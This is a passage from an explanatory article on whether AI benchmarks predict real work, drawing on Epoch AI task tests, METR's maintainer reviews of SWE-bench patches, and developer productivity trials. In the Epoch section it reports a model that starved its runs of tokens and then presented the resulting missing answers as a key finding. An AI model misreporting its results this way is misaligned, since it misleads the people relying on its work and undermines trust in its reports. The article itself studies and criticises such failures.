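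The researchers suspect that newer models are stable because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. If so, the stability may not extend to questions without a calculable answer. They found some support for this in scenarios where models were cautious. Small changes in wording moved the normalized certainty equivalent by 0.15 to 0.24 when the prompt left it unclear what the model should aim for, but by only 0.01 to 0.06 when the prompt stated a firm threshold, such as a point at which a bridge would close.

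Stability can even make a question useless for comparing systems. If every model always switches at 10 tokens, we can't use the answer to predict how the models will differ elsewhere.

The study does test prediction within its own set of questions. The team used each model's choices on purely numerical gambles to predict its choices in 21 other conditions, 13 of them written scenarios on topics such as medicine, farming and computing resources. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro clearly departed from the prediction in only one, an investment decision for a pension fund. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious than predicted in nine of the 13 scenarios.

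All of these were still hypothetical choices between option A and option B. Mikaelson and colleagues say the results are not guaranteed to predict how agents act, and they leave that question to future research. They also cite evidence that models' stated preferences do not correlate strongly with their behavior as agents.

### Realistic tests and their disagreements

Many benchmark developers try to make scores more informative by making the tasks resemble a job. For APEX-Agents, according to Epoch AI, investment banking analysts, consultants and corporate lawyers wrote tasks from scratch and placed them in simulated computer environments full of irrelevant files. But realism is neither necessary nor sufficient for predictive validity, which a test has if the systems that score higher on it also do better in real work. Tests with simulated customers, for example, resemble customer service,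 but most of those customers are easier to serve than real people.

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric based on the standards for employees, and the score was the share of rubric items that the work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

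The November round included their successors. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard. The two models in the title roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Yet when people graded their work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

The index would not have helped someone choose between the two models for this work, but that does not show that it is generally a poor predictor. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that their predecessors scored 166 and 164 on the index, and these older models also tied on the October work tasks. The index therefore matched the work scores for one pair of models and missed a large gap for the other. Chance may explain part of that gap, because grading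 by hand limits the number of tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points.

A score of 65% also does not mean a model can take over 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues say staff would have rejected or revised all of these outputs. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was studying. Most of the report might have met the rubric, but a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

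Epoch AI has some evidence connecting its scores to actual use. It removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it has since partly automated that step in its daily work. This is only one task, and the people who ran the test also decided what to automate.

Realistic tests can also rank the same models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they found it weak at software engineering. Both rankings could be accurate for the work tested, since one model can be better than another at chip design but worse at writing research articles. A buyer therefore needs to know what kind of work a test represents as well as how realistic it is.

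The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a market outcome by using real freelance projects. Its main measure is the share of projects where judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the human freelancer's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out, but the newer models also ran in stronger harnesses, so not all of the increase comes from the models. The scores also depend on judges' verdicts, which are only a proxy for those of paying clients.

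Epoch AI recommends testing AI systems more often in settings where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions. AI systems could also submit articles to law reviews or enter short-story contests. These judgments take longer and cost more than automated scoring, but people outside AI already care about the results.

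### Passing tests and passing review

Software projects have a judging practice of this kind, in which maintainers, the people responsible for a project, review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the code. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written patches as they normally would. The patches came from five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

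They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for strict or inconsistent reviewing:

adjusted acceptance = acceptance of the model's patches / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%. After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

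A benchmark can still predict acceptance well despite a gap of this kind. If maintainers always accepted exactly half of the patches that passed, the test score would be enough to forecast acceptance. The predictions fail when either the test score or the acceptance rate improves without the other. Claude Opus 4 had 60 patches that passed the tests, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose only from 60 to 63, and most of the improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure.

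Five models are too few to show how often this happens. METR also found that acceptance was improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. For only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

The conditions differed from normal review. Maintainers could not run the project's automatic checks, but METR told them that the patches had passed tests and asked them not to penalize missing tests. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise. METR therefore does not claim that the models are incapable of passing review. An earlier METR comparison tested one model on 18 harder tasks, with METR's own staff as reviewers. The human solutions to those tasks changed over 500 lines of code on average, compared with about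 17 in the newer study, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Developers with and without AI

Even a patch that a maintainer would accept may not save anyone time. According to Dubach, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks from their own projects in a 2025 METR trial. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer when they could use it, though they believed it had made them 20% faster.

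At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The trial shows that AI tools can slow down skilled developers on code they know well even when models score this high. Because METR assigned the tasks at random, the difference in time is good evidence of how the tools affected these developers' speed. The trial cannot show whether a benchmark predicts which AI system will help most, because it compared work with and without AI rather than work with different AI systems.

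METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates, where a negative number means that AI saved time:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

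METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and the cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Developers also found it hard to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

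An outside reanalysis suggests that developers can partly predict where AI will help. In the later trial, developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI before learning which condition it would be in. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates that AI made work 6% faster overall, and 12% faster on tasks where developers had expected a substantial benefit. These forecasts are a simple example of predictions recorded in advance and compared with real outcomes, and a benchmark that claims to predict usefulness should do at least as well.

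METR's newest design, used in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares AI systems with each other. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script for further training a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up in the work.

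Because everyone does the same task, participants cannot leave out the work they would hate to do without AI. But the task is narrow and easy to score, like a benchmark item, so the result may not apply to less clearly defined research. The pilot compares only two models. Repeating it with 20 models and several tasks would provide the outcomes for a validation study.

### Testing AI within teams

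In *MIT Technology Review* in March 2026, Angela Aristidou proposed assessing AI over long periods within the teams that use it. Such an assessment could detect effects that a test of the system alone misses. For instance, the review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found appeared only because other people had to review developers' extra code.

Such results arrive slowly, and models change in the meantime. The leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in Epoch AI's October test both had successors in its November test. A six-month trial that began in October would end after many users had replaced the models it tested. Letting the team upgrade during the trial would be more realistic, but then no single model would have produced the result.

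Comparing results between teams is also hard, because teams differ in skill, workload and how much training they receive. Suppose teams' output varies with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference between two AI systems. The number of teams they need for each system is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (30 / 10)² ≈ 141

Measuring each team's output before the trial would reduce this number, but the study would still be far larger than most organizations could run. A smaller study can help an organization decide whether its own team benefits, even if it doesn't rank AI systems for other organizations.

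The longitudinal proposal by Mitchell and colleagues at Google (2026) measures change in the users rather than how well the AI performs. The two are separate outcomes, because a person could come to rely more on an AI system, or become more skilled with it, while the system's performance stays the same. A test like Switch-SWE might predict how many interrupted jobs an agent finishes, but there is no obvious reason for it to predict how the person supervising the agent will change.

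### A feasible study

GSM-Symbolic, InterruptBench and Switch-SWE compare systems on their own tasks, not on results in deployment. A software company with a steady supply of bug reports could test whether scores like these predict such results:

1. The company chooses 20 combinations of model and harness, from as many developers as possible, and keeps their versions fixed for the whole study.
2. Before any live work, it gives every system the same 200 coding tasks under four conditions: unchanged, reworded, with a change to the request partway through, and in a session that switches between tasks. It records pass@1 and the drop under each disturbance.
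3. It assigns 3,000 incoming bug reports to the systems at random, 150 to each. The developers who review the fixes do not know which system wrote them.
4. It counts a fix as a success if reviewers merge it after at most one round of comments and nobody has to undo it within 30 days.
5. It predicts each system's success rate from pass@1 alone, then from pass@1 and one of the other scores. For each prediction, it fits the equation without any models from the same developer, so that close relatives cannot make the forecast look better than it is.

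At 20 minutes per review, the study would take about 1,000 hours of reviewers' time, although the company would have to review many of those fixes anyway. With 150 reports, the measured success rate of a system that succeeds half the time would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The number of systems limits the study more. A correlation of 0.5 across 20 systems has a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.77, so the study could detect only a large improvement over pass@1.

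The company could learn more by recording which live jobs someone interrupted or changed partway through. If the switching score measures what its name suggests, it should improve predictions mainly for those jobs. If it improves predictions just as much for the other jobs, it is probably another measure of general coding ability.

A cheaper version needs only one system. The company could sort its requests into 60 types, measure how much rewording the requests lowers the system's success rate on each type, and check whether the system fails more often in use than pass@1 predicts on the types with the largest drops. This would show where the system needs closer review, but not which system to buy.
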